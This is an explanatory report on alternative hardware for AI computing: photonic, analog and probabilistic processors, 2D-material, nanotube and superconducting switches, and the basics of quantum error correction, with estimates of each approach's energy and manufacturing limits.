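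Higher precision increases the energy needed for conversion because each extra bit halves the tolerable error. A detector that receives M photons has a random error of about √M, or a fraction 1/√M of the signal, so each extra bit takes four times as much light, and going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much. A digital multiplier grows only about fourfold over the same range. At low precision, the circuits' fixed energy use often matters more than the noise, so total energy use rises more slowly, but Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* confirms that the energy of photonic computing rises exponentially with precision, and in some cases faster. AI's move towards 4-bit numbers therefore helps analog chips more than digital ones.

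The sums need more bits than the numbers being multiplied. The product of two 8-bit numbers can have 16 bits, and adding 128 such products can produce a 23-bit total. An 8-bit converter at the output would discard the lowest 15 bits. Lightmatter, an American photonics company, keeps some of them by amplifying the analog signal before conversion and dividing the digital result by the same factor. Amplifying by eight keeps three more bits but risks cutting off the largest sums. The company also groups its numbers into blocks and scales each block by its largest value, so that a block of small numbers uses the converter's full range.

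### How much would free arithmetic save?

Even if a chip's arithmetic used no energy, the rest of the chip would use as much as before. Suppose that arithmetic takes 30% of the energy and memory, wiring and control take the other 70%. Making arithmetic ten times as efficient would cut the chip's total energy use by a factor of 1.37, and eliminating arithmetic's energy use entirely would raise that factor only to 1/0.7, or 1.43. Improving arithmetic alone can cut the total tenfold only if arithmetic takes at least 90% of the energy.

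Lightmatter's founder, Nick Harris, acknowledges that data transfer would limit overall efficiency even if the arithmetic took almost no energy. A machine that also stored its weights where it did the arithmetic would save more. If fetching weights took 40% of the energy in the same example, eliminating the energy used for both fetching and arithmetic would cut the total by a factor of 3.3. An analog memory array is therefore more promising for AI than a photonic processor that has to load its weights from ordinary memory, as long as engineers can make the arrays large and accurate enough.

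### What the optical machines have done

*Nature* published papers on two photonic processors in April 2025. Lightmatter's has four 128 × 128 cores and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second, or one multiplication per nanosecond at each of its 65,536 positions. It uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That comes to about 1.2 picojoules per multiplication, which is about 75 times the conversion energy in the 128 × 128 example and one and a half times what a B100 uses at 16 bits.

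Light uses only 2% of the power, and the electronics use the rest. The package has 50 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. It also has about a million photonic components, which drift with temperature, so each has its own circuits to keep it stable. Lightmatter's control chips use an older 12-nanometre process, so newer silicon would narrow the gap. Physics World reports that the team believes a single chip could hold a 512 × 512 core, which would also spread each conversion over four times as many multiplications.

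The processor ran ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015, BERT, a language model from 2018, and a program that plays Atari games. According to Lightmatter, it ran the networks unchanged, which earlier photonic chips had not managed with models of this kind. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of ResNet kept 97.8% of its normal accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This is good evidence that photonic hardware can be accurate enough for real networks, but it isn't evidence that the hardware saves energy.

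Lightelligence's processor, PACE, is a single 64 × 64 array with an average precision of 7.61 bits. Its 2025 results are for Ising problems, in which a program looks for the best settings of many linked two-way switches. The method feeds each output back in as the next input, so it benefits from the processor's short delay of 3 nanoseconds per cycle. The engineers add noise to help the search escape poor solutions. Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, report that PACE finished about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Language models have a different bottleneck, which is reading billions of weights.

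Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital signals. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) describes a loop in which 16 tiny lights shine onto 16 detectors through a panel that stores the weights. Analog electronics then apply the other steps of the network and drive the lights again. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The loop repeats until the signals stop changing, and a converter reads them only at the end. With nine trips, the machine does 72 multiplications for each input or output conversion, compared with 8 for a single trip. The loop also corrects some of the noise, because it pulls the signals towards the same final state each time.

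The loop needs a kind of network called an equilibrium model, whose answer is the state it settles into. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, instead passes data through a fixed sequence of layers. The prototype holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 separate small models in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and its predictions matched those of its digital simulation on 99.8% of the inputs. But an ordinary computer first compressed each image from 784 numbers to 16, which takes 12,544 multiplications, while the optics did about 2,300.

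Kalinin and colleagues estimate that a full-scale machine would perform 500 trillion operations per joule at 8 bits, against 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs. The estimate is for a machine with 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the prototype, and parts running at 2 gigahertz or more. The prototype's lights work at up to 200 megahertz. The larger machine is plausible because the design uses parts with an established manufacturing base, but nobody has measured its energy use.

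### Drawing samples from noise

Generating an image with a diffusion model takes random numbers as well as arithmetic. A digital chip needs extra operations to compute the random numbers, while a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, gets them from noise. A p-bit is a small circuit whose output jumps between two states, and an input voltage sets how much time it spends in each. Extropic, an American start-up, has built p-bits from ordinary transistors. Readings from one of them must be at least about 100 nanoseconds apart to count as independent samples.

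Separate p-bits are independent, but the pixels of an image depend on one another, so Extropic's design sets each p-bit's voltage from the states of its neighbours. Each state counts as +1 or −1, and a p-bit is in state +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), where s is the weighted sum of its neighbours' states plus a fixed bias. With one neighbour, a weight of 0.5 and no bias, the two p-bits agree 73% of the time. After many rounds of updates, how often each pattern appears depends on the weights, and training adjusts the weights until the common patterns resemble the training data.

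This works poorly for varied data. A network that has learned both aeroplanes and dogs produces few patterns in between, so it can get stuck making aeroplanes for a very long time. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) solve this by chaining up to eight networks in the style of a diffusion model. Each network removes some of the noise, so no single network has to represent everything at once.

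The team, most of whom work at Extropic, estimate that such a chip could match GPU-based models on a simple benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The benchmark was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with each pixel reduced to black or white. The team multiplied 8 networks by 250 rounds of updates, a 70 × 70 grid of p-bits per network and 2 femtojoules per update to get about 20 nanojoules per image. The 2-femtojoule figure, roughly 700,000 times the Landauer limit, combines data on a random-bit circuit with calculated figures for the wiring and control. The images came from a GPU that simulated the chip. For the GPU-based models, the team divided the number of FLOPs by the manufacturer's rated efficiency, which underestimates the GPU's real energy use and so makes the chip's advantage look smaller.

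A bigger problem is that the 10,000-fold figure does not carry over to harder data. For CIFAR-10's colour photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues had to add an ordinary neural network that translates between images and p-bits. The combination matched a purely conventional model whose network was ten times as large, which implies an energy saving of about tenfold even if the p-bits use no energy. The team calls this a naive first attempt, and better training may improve it.

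Language models have less use for efficient random sampling, because they make only one random choice per token, after all the arithmetic. Image generators both run a neural network and draw random samples. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes shifting more of their work to the sampling step, which probabilistic hardware could make fast. To use this approach, an AI company would have to adopt new models as well as new chips, and the new models would have to be as good as the ones they replace.

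Two 2026 experiments used larger probabilistic machines built from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), digital chips whose circuits engineers can rewire. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) compares one with a GPU on a task that involves finding the lowest-energy state of a network. In measurements at a million p-bits, the FPGA machine was 17 to 25 times faster and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. FPGAs are usually less efficient than chips built for one job, so a dedicated version could do better.

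Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, report a speedup of about 33,000 times on a small factoring problem. Nearly all of it comes from a new formulation that uses two continuous variables instead of 133 binary ones and runs about 3,000 times faster on the same ordinary processor. Running it on an FPGA speeds it up by another factor of 11, or only 1.2 when the program gradually lowers the temperature during the search. The FPGA uses digitally generated random numbers, so the experiment doesn't test physical noise.

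Extropic's next chip, Z1, will allow a better test. *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the chip's design was finished, with 269,568 p-bits and 215,904 adjustable connection strengths, and that it should use less than a watt. If each p-bit updates 50 million times a second, one watt works out to 74 femtojoules per update, so the specification doesn't confirm the estimate of 2 femtojoules. A 70-billion-weight language model has about 324,000 times as many weights as one Z1 has connection strengths. Extropic plans to give customers early access in 2027.

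Normal Computing, a start-up with teams in the United States and Britain, is taking a similar approach. Its CN101 chip, which uses noise to solve systems of linear equations and draw samples, worked in its first test in August 2025. The company aims for a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency. ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, cautions in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that it is still unclear how far the approach can scale or whether it will work across different models. Normal Computing plans a second chip in 2026 to run high-resolution diffusion models and a third, in late 2027 or early 2028, to generate video.

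### Training, testing and sales

Training is harder than inference for analog hardware because it requires sending error signals backwards through the network and then making very small changes to the weights. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so a small enough change has no effect. *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* describes the usual workaround, which is to train a simulation of the hardware and copy the result across. Mistakes in the simulation carry over to the hardware, so that project adjusted the optical hardware directly by trial and error. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* also reports training on the device itself, with images of 112 × 112 pixels. Both tasks were far smaller than training a language model.

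| Machine | Task | Comparison with a GPU | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | ResNet, BERT, Atari games | Accuracy only | On digital hardware |
| Lightelligence | Ising problems | Speed, against commercial GPUs | Not needed |
| Microsoft | Digits, clothing, simple curves | Projected energy | In a digital simulation |
| Extropic | Black-and-white clothing images | Modelled energy | In a GPU simulation |
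| Million-p-bit FPGA | Optimisation | Measured speed and energy | Not needed |

None of these experiments compared the new hardware with a current GPU on a current language model. By contrast, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, ran several leading open models on Jalapeño, a digital chip from OpenAI, and found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test. OpenAI finished the design about 16 months after hiring the project's first engineers. Because digital designers can move this quickly, an analog chip has to beat the digital chips on sale when it arrives.

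ARIA has committed £50 million to a laboratory where start-ups can test new AI hardware, which could supply the missing comparisons. Extropic (2026) says it has signed a letter of intent with the US Commerce Department for up to $75 million. It has shipped dozens of desktop test systems, built around a chip that Extropic (2025) calls too small to be commercially useful. Optical processors have been on the market for longer. In *LightOn Optical Processing Unit*, Brossollet, Cappelli and colleagues (2021) called their company's product the first photonic AI accelerator available to buy.

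Lightmatter now sells light mainly as a way to move data between chips. It showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, and its *Building What Comes Next* lists only interconnect products among them. One of these, the Passage M1000, carries 114 terabits (about 14 terabytes) a second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Harris calls the photonic processor a look at what may come later and writes that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips.

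## Can a different switch replace the silicon transistor?

Engineers could also keep the digital design of today's chips and change only the switch. The main candidates are transistors a few atoms thick, transistors made from carbon nanotubes, and superconducting switches that work close to absolute zero. Like optical and analog processors, any of them would reduce the energy or time each operation takes by a fixed factor.

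### Why silicon's voltage stopped falling

In a transistor, current flows from the source terminal to the drain terminal through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. A thin insulator separates the channel from the control terminal, called the gate. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel holds electrons back. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier and lets them through.

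Heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier even when the transistor is off. Their number follows the same e^(−E/kT) rule as errors in stored bits, so cutting the current tenfold requires raising the barrier by kT ln 10. At 300 kelvin, that takes at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage. Cutting the current 100,000-fold therefore takes at least 300 millivolts, and the transistor needs additional voltage beyond that to carry a strong current when on.

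If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked one nanoamp at 0.7 volts, the chip would waste 56 watts. If the transistors turned on at a voltage 60 millivolts lower, the leakage would rise tenfold to 560 watts, most of the 700 watts for which Nvidia rates the whole chip. This is why supply voltages, which fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1 volt in the mid-2000s, have barely fallen since. As a result, chipmakers lost one of their best ways to save energy.

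Transistors with shorter channels leak more current. When the drain is very close to the source, the drain's voltage also lowers the barrier between them, and electrons get through even when the gate is off. *Fast Growth of Centimeter-Scale Molybdenum Disulfide Single Crystal for Energy-Efficient Logic Circuits* lists this effect, drain-induced barrier lowering, among the reasons silicon is approaching its limit.

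A thinner channel helps because all of it lies close to the gate. The drain's influence reaches into the channel over a distance roughly proportional to the square root of the product of the channel's and insulator's thicknesses. Thinning the channel from 5 nanometres, about the thickness of the silicon sheets in the newest transistors, to 0.7 nanometres cuts that distance by a factor of √(5/0.7), or about 2.7, so the channel can be shorter by about the same factor with the same leakage.

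Silicon that thin conducts badly, because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces, where atoms have broken bonds. Molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), one of the materials engineers call two-dimensional (2D), forms flat layers three atoms thick with no broken bonds on their faces. A carbon nanotube, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide, also has no broken bonds on its surface.

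These channels are still subject to the 60-millivolt limit because electrons have to climb over a barrier. The best MoS₂ transistors come close to the limit, as *Scalable Inter‐Dielectric Engineering via Vapor‐Phase Synthesis Process for Top‐Gate MoS2 Thin‐Film Transistor* notes. Tunnel transistors, in which electrons pass through the barrier instead, can get below the limit, but so far they have carried too little current to be fast.

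The expected gain from 2D channels is modest. *Correction: A Valuable and Low-Budget Process Scheme of Equivalized 1 nm Technology Node Based on 2D Materials* models MoS₂ transistors as replacements for silicon ones near the end of the industry's roadmap. It finds clock speeds 28% to 36% higher at the same power, which means each operation uses 22% to 26% less energy. The CMOS ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated would still apply, since these circuits charge and discharge wires just as silicon ones do.

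### What engineers have built

The first MoS₂ processor, in 2017, had 115 transistors and handled one bit at a time, according to the review *Post-Moore two-dimensional integrated electronics for angstrom-nodes*. In April 2025, a team from Fudan University in Shanghai described RV32-WUJI, an MoS₂ processor with 5,900 transistors, in *Nature*. It runs RISC-V, an open set of machine instructions, on 32-bit numbers, but still adds them one bit at a time. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) gives the transistors' channel length as 3 micrometres, about what Intel used in silicon in 1978.

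The chip added 1946 and 25, then added 53 to the result. It ran at 1 kilohertz, compared with 1.83 gigahertz for Nvidia's H100, and drew 0.43 milliwatts at 4 volts. It therefore used 0.43 microjoules per clock cycle, enough energy for Nvidia's B100 to perform about two million 8-bit floating-point operations.

Part of the waste comes from using only n-type transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high. In such a circuit, a NOT gate needs a second transistor that always conducts a little, so current flows through the gate whenever its output is 0. CMOS avoids this by pairing each n-type transistor with a p-type one, which conducts when the gate voltage is low, so one of the two is always off.

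Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues built such pairs from MoS₂ and tungsten diselenide in *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (2025), also published in *Nature*. Their computer has a single instruction and runs on less than 3 volts at up to 25 kilohertz, a speed limited by stray capacitance in the circuit. The lowest switching energy was about 100 picojoules, 500 times what a B100 uses for a whole 8-bit FLOP. The team, at Penn State University, made more than 1,000 transistors of each type, according to The Express Tribune's *Penn State builds world’s first 2D computer using atom-thin materials*.

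The nanotube machine is closer to an AI chip. *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small grid of units, built from 3,000 nanotube transistors, that multiply 2-bit numbers and add the products. Each unit passes its numbers to the next, so the chip uses every number several times after fetching it. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* reports a power of 295 microwatts and an efficiency of a trillion operations per joule, but the efficiency figure comes from a simulation of an 8-bit version with 180-nanometre features. That efficiency is a fifth of the B100's, which would be impressive for a feature size that silicon reached around 1999, if a real chip matched the simulation.

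| Machine | Channel | Transistors | Bits handled at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotube tensor processor (2024) | Carbon nanotubes | 3,000 | 2 |
| RV32-WUJI (2025) | MoS₂ | 5,900 | 1 |
| Penn State computer (2025) | MoS₂ and tungsten diselenide | Over 1,000 of each type made | 1 |
| MAGIC-1000 (2026) | MoS₂ | Over 1,400 | 4 |

MAGIC-1000, by Nanjing University, Suzhou Laboratory and Huawei, has fewer transistors than RV32-WUJI but packs them much more tightly. Electronics For You's *2D Chip Opens New Path for Computing* gives its density as 9,336 transistors per square millimetre. RV32-WUJI, which measures 6 by 6 millimetres, has about 165 per square millimetre, and an H100 has about 100 million. MAGIC-1000 also stores the data it is working on on the chip itself, while earlier 2D computers needed external storage.

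### From thousands of transistors to a hundred billion

Today's AI accelerators have roughly 10¹¹ transistors, about 17 million times as many as RV32-WUJI. In the Fudan team's process, 99.92% of individual transistors worked. If transistor failures were the only problem, about 40% of the team's 1,152-transistor registers (small memories) would have worked (0.9992¹¹⁵² ≈ 0.40), but only 7% did. The additional failures may have come from faulty wiring or from transistors that worked but switched at the wrong voltage. The team blamed unstable equipment and a cleanroom that lets in more contamination than a factory's.

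For half of all chips with 10¹¹ transistors to work perfectly, no more than about one transistor in 140 billion could fail. Manufacturers relax this requirement by switching off faulty blocks, but the Fudan process would still have to improve by many factors of ten. Some nanotubes are also metallic and never turn off. If one tube in a million were metallic, a chip with 10¹¹ single-tube transistors would have 100,000 that never turned off.

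Tuning the process takes many attempts. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) describes a 120-transistor MoS₂ processor whose makers ran about 130 batches, adjusting the crystal growth, the layout and the fabrication steps. Nearly every individual transistor then worked, as did 96.5% of the arithmetic units. But only 79.5% of the control units worked, and 61.5% of the latches, which each store one bit.

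A 2D transistor is also hard to connect. Electrons face another barrier where metal meets a semiconductor, which adds resistance. Silicon manufacturers thin this barrier by doping the silicon under the contact, firing ions of another element into it. The same bombardment would wreck a layer three atoms thick, so engineers have kept the resistance down with large contacts, which prevent the transistors from shrinking. Doping also sets the voltage at which a silicon transistor turns on. The Fudan team had to set this voltage in other ways, including by choosing aluminium or gold for the gate.

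Growing a good insulator on MoS₂ is difficult too, because its surface has no broken bonds for the insulator to attach to. Defects where the two materials meet then slow the electrons. DonanımHaber's *Araştırmacılar, 2D yarı iletkenlerde önemli bir darboğazı aşmayı başardı* reports a possible solution from a Taiwanese team that included researchers at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. The team deposited a thin film of aluminium on the MoS₂ and oxidised it into a layer 0.42 nanometres thick. The main insulator grew smoothly on top, and the electrons kept most of their speed.

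P-type materials have lagged behind n-type ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Medium-scale integrated circuits based on p-type 2D semiconducting MoTe2* that a major bottleneck is the lack of a p-type material that manufacturers can produce at scale. They made uniform 4-inch films of one candidate, molybdenum ditelluride, and built circuits from them.

The strongest sign that factories could make 2D transistors came in June 2026, when TSMC, the equipment maker ASML and imec, a Belgian semiconductor research centre, put n-type and p-type 2D transistors on the same 300-millimetre wafer, the industry's standard size. Semiconductor Today's report, *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026), describes transistors spaced 50 nanometres apart, with channels as short as 28 nanometres. The partners laid the 2D material over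 tungsten contacts already in the wafer, which kept the contacts small without hurting performance. The spacing suits the most advanced chips, but only 94% of the transistors worked, far too few for even a small processor.

Material quality is also a problem in factories. *Integration and electrical evaluation of WS2 and MoS2 fets* reports that tungsten disulfide grown directly on silicon dioxide in a pilot line formed defective grains a few tens of nanometres wide. The material's mobility, a measure of how fast electrons move in a given electric field, was about 3 square centimetres per volt-second, compared with more than 100 in good MoS₂ transistors.

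Shanghai Atomic Technology, which Fudan's Bao Wenzhong founded in February 2025, has a much faster schedule. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (2026) announced a demonstration line for the WUJI processor, with full-scale production due by June 2026. CNews' *Китай готовит к запуску серийное производство чипов без кремния* (2026) reports that the company aims to match 90-nanometre silicon in 2026, 28-nanometre in 2027, and 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre in 2028. Silicon manufacturers took about 16 years to go from 90 nanometres to 5. Given the yields the Fudan team published, the 2028 targets are hard to believe for any chip with billions of transistors.

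### Switching with superconductors

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. Pairs of electrons tunnel through the barrier with no voltage across it, as long as the current stays below a critical value. If an incoming pulse pushes the current over that value, the junction produces a voltage of about 2 millivolts for about a picosecond. The voltage added up over the pulse's duration is always 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds, because magnetic flux in a superconducting loop comes in fixed units. In a common design, a pulse during a clock cycle means 1 and no pulse means 0. Superconducting qubits also use Josephson junctions, but these pulse circuits store ordinary bits.

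Each switching event uses energy roughly equal to the critical current times that fixed total. For a critical current of 0.1 milliamps, this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules (0.2 attojoules), which matches the figure in imec's slides at IMAPSource. It is about 70 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, not counting the energy used for cooling.

The heat leaves the chip at about 4 kelvin, where real refrigerators need far more than the minimum of 74 joules of work per joule of heat, and small ones are the worst. Slides from imec that SEMI (2021), a chip industry association, published project the following savings over Nvidia systems as machines grow:

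| Refrigerator power per watt of heat removed | Energy saving after cooling |
|---|---|
| 5,500 watts | 7 times |
| 1,750 watts | 23 times |
| 450 watts | 90 times |
| 325 watts | 124 times |
| 250 watts | 160 times |

In every row, the two numbers multiply to about 40,000, the advantage imec assumes before cooling. At 325 watts per watt, one switch takes 65 attojoules in total. Charging a micrometre of ordinary chip wire to 0.7 volts takes about 100 attojoules, so replacing short connections saves little. But a millimetre takes about 100,000 attojoules, while a superconducting wire carries a pulse the same distance with almost no loss, so most of the possible saving is in moving data.

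The projected gains warrant some caution. The slides also describe a three-rack machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOPs a second and draws 320 kilowatts including cooling, which works out to 3.1 trillion FLOPs per joule. If that is 124 times the Nvidia system's efficiency, the Nvidia system managed only about 25 billion FLOPs per joule, a thirtieth of the A100's 16-bit rating. The figure may be this low because the comparison used 64-bit arithmetic or the measured performance of whole systems. If the superconducting machine's FLOPs are 16-bit, its projected efficiency is only about 25% better than the B100's rating, although that rating excludes the power used by the rest of the server and the building's cooling.

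Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, who worked on this technology at imec, are on the founding team of Snowcap Compute, an American start-up. Snowcap claims about 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, including the energy used for cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). If silicon keeps improving by 40% a year, it will close that gap in about ten years. Snowcap's claim is still a forecast, since the company expected its first chip by the end of 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Snowcap Compute Launches with $23M to Revolutionize AI and Quantum Computing*.

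MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working on a design that uses less energy. Johnson (2026), in a presentation on the laboratory's circuits, gives about 10⁻²¹ joules per bit operation for logic that switches gradually, much like the adiabatic circuits described earlier. Cooling multiplies that energy by 325, which brings it to about 110 times the room-temperature Landauer limit. The laboratory is also trying to stop stray magnetic flux from getting trapped in the superconductor, where it can disturb the circuits.

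### Too few junctions and too little cold memory

Superconducting circuits take up a lot of space. A loop that holds one unit of flux needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries at a current of 0.1 milliamps, and in ordinary niobium wiring that takes tens of micrometres of wire. Compounds such as niobium titanium nitride provide more inductance per micrometre, so the loops can be smaller. According to Rouse (2026), niobium circuits have features of about 250 nanometres and tolerate only 200 °C during manufacture. Circuits made with imec's niobium titanium nitride process can have 50-nanometre features and survive more than 420 °C, which makes them compatible with standard factory steps.

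*Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400Mdevices/cm2* (Herr, Herr and colleagues, 2023) describes a process designed for 400 million Josephson junctions per square centimetre. In September 2026, Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density* reported that imec had reached 3.8 million, a record for the field, with wires 30 nanometres wide and junctions as small as 150 nanometres. That is about one hundredth of the density in the 2023 design and less than one two-thousandth of an H100's transistor density.

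Low density limits memory most. A language model with 70 billion one-byte weights has 560 billion bits. Even if each bit took only one junction, storing them would take about 15 square metres of chip at imec's 2026 density, or 1,400 square centimetres, the area of two 300-millimetre wafers, at the 2023 design density. Real memory cells need several junctions each. The weights could instead be kept in ordinary warm memory, but fetching one bit from there takes about 5 picojoules, roughly 77,000 times the energy of switching a junction, including cooling.

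## How can a quantum computer give reliable answers from unreliable parts?

A good quantum computer makes roughly one error in every thousand operations on pairs of qubits. Many applications need fewer than one in ten billion, according to Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), and factoring a large number would take trillions of operations. At one error per thousand, a program of 1,000 operations finishes without an error 37% of the time, but a program of 10,000 does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Rerunning a program until it works is therefore practical only for short programs, so the machine has to find and correct errors while it runs longer ones.

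### Why qubits can't simply be copied

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by repeating it. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* describes the simplest method, which writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111 and takes a majority vote. If each bit flips with probability 0.01, the vote is wrong only when at least two bits flip, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With five bits, the probability of a wrong vote falls to about 0.00001. But if each bit flips more than half the time, extra copies make the vote less reliable. The error rate at which extra copies stop helping is called the threshold. It is as high as one half here only because the example assumes that the vote itself introduces no errors.

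Quantum mechanics does not allow this kind of copying. A controlled-NOT gate copies a 0 or a 1 onto a second qubit, but it acts on each part of a superposition separately, so an equal superposition becomes the entangled pair described earlier, which gives only 00 or 11 when measured. Two true copies would give 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. Any other copying device fails for the same reason, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Taking a vote is also a problem, because measuring the qubits destroys their amplitudes.

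Qubits can also fail in more ways. A bit flip swaps the amplitudes of 0 and 1. A phase flip reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1, so contributions that should cancel instead reinforce each other.

### Finding errors without seeing the data

A qubit can't be copied, but its amplitudes can be spread over several qubits. Two controlled-NOT gates turn a qubit with amplitudes a and b into three entangled qubits with amplitude a for 000 and b for 111. To check whether the first two agree, the machine sets a helper qubit to 0 and applies a controlled-NOT from each of them to the helper. The helper flips once for each of them that is 1, so it ends at 0 if they agree and at 1 if they differ. Since 000 and 111 give the same result, measuring the helper reveals nothing about a or b and leaves them intact.

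| Error | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree |
| Qubit 1 flipped | Differ | Agree |
| Qubit 2 flipped | Differ | Differ |
| Qubit 3 flipped | Agree | Differ |

The results of these parity checks form the syndrome, which shows which qubit to correct.

Most real disturbances are smaller than a full flip. A stray field might turn a qubit slightly, leaving an amplitude of 0.995 for the correct state and 0.1 for the flipped one. *Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012) shows that the check itself either removes such an error or turns it into a full flip. In this example, it removes the error 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it produces a full flip, which the syndrome reveals. The code therefore only has to correct full flips, even though a qubit can drift by any amount.

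Three-qubit repetition makes phase flips worse, because a phase flip on any of the three qubits reverses the sign of b. A Hadamard gate turns a phase flip into a bit flip, so a second set of checks, with Hadamards added, can catch phase flips. The two sets must not disturb each other. A bit-flip check and a phase-flip check interfere if they share one data qubit, but the effects cancel if they share two.

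### The surface code

The surface code, which grew out of work by the physicist Alexei Kitaev in the 1990s, arranges both kinds of check on a flat grid, where qubits only need to interact with nearby ones. It stores one logical qubit in a square of d × d data qubits. Another d² − 1 measurement qubits sit between them, each checking up to four neighbours, for a total of 2d² − 1 qubits. The smallest useful version, d = 3, takes 17 qubits, and d = 7 takes 97.

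A single bit flip in the middle of the grid changes the two checks beside it. If the next data qubit also flips, the check between them changes twice and looks normal, so only the ends of a chain of errors show up. A chain that runs from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge changes no checks but flips the logical qubit. The number of errors in the shortest such chain is called the code distance, d.

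The decoder, the classical program that works out which errors occurred, can fail well before that. In an example from Fowler and colleagues, a row of five data qubits produces the same syndrome whether the second and third qubits flip or the first, fourth and fifth do. The decoder assumes two flips because they are more likely than three. If three happened, the correction completes a chain across the grid and corrupts the logical qubit. A code of distance d can therefore always correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors when d is odd. If the machine discards faulty runs instead of correcting them, the same code can detect up to d − 1 errors.

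The check results can be wrong too, so the machine repeats all the checks in every cycle. A misread check usually returns to normal in the next cycle, while a flipped data qubit leaves the neighbouring checks changed in later cycles. The control software can record the flip and adjust later readings instead of flipping the qubit back, which could introduce another error.

### The threshold theorem

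Bigger codes have more parts that can fail, so they help only if they correct errors faster than they add them. In the late 1990s, three groups independently proved that this is possible: Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or; Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek; and Kitaev. By their threshold theorem, a quantum computer can run a computation of any length with as small a chance of failure as its designers want, provided every component's probability of failure is below a fixed threshold. The number of extra gates per useful gate grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

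The theorem needs several assumptions about the noise and the machine:

- The error rate must stay below a constant however large the computation gets, as *Level Reduction and the Quantum Threshold Theorem* explains.
- Errors may be correlated, but the probability that they strike every qubit in a particular set has to fall exponentially with the size of the set, according to the theorist Daniel Gottesman's *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2009).
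- The machine must run many gates in parallel and keep preparing fresh helper qubits. Otherwise, as *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* (2013) notes, qubits collect too many errors while they wait, and old helpers become too noisy to measure anything.

Many proofs also assume that qubits never leak into states other than 0 and 1 and that classical computers can keep up. Gottesman wrote in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* that he knew of no device that met all the common assumptions. Theorists have since relaxed some of them. The theorem also holds, for example, when a gate always turns a qubit slightly too far. Some sceptics still doubt that the noise in large machines will meet the remaining conditions.

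The threshold depends on the code. The first codes required fewer than one error in 10,000 operations. In 2006, researchers found that an optimised surface code could tolerate about one in 100. Fowler and colleagues simulated more types of error and put the surface code's threshold at 0.57% per step.

### How quickly errors fall

Below the threshold, the logical error rate of a surface code approximately follows

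p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and d is the code distance. The exponent is the number of errors it takes to mislead the decoder. Raising d by two increases the exponent by one, so the logical error rate falls by a factor of p_th/p. This is the suppression factor, Λ. If the threshold is 1% and the physical error rate is 0.1%, Λ is 10.

Fowler and colleagues found a constant of about 0.03 in front of the formula. Using it for illustration, the error rates per cycle are:

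| Code distance | Physical qubits | Error rate if Λ = 2 | Error rate if Λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 7.5 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 97 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 11 | 241 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 21 | 881 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 69 | 9,521 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻³⁷ |

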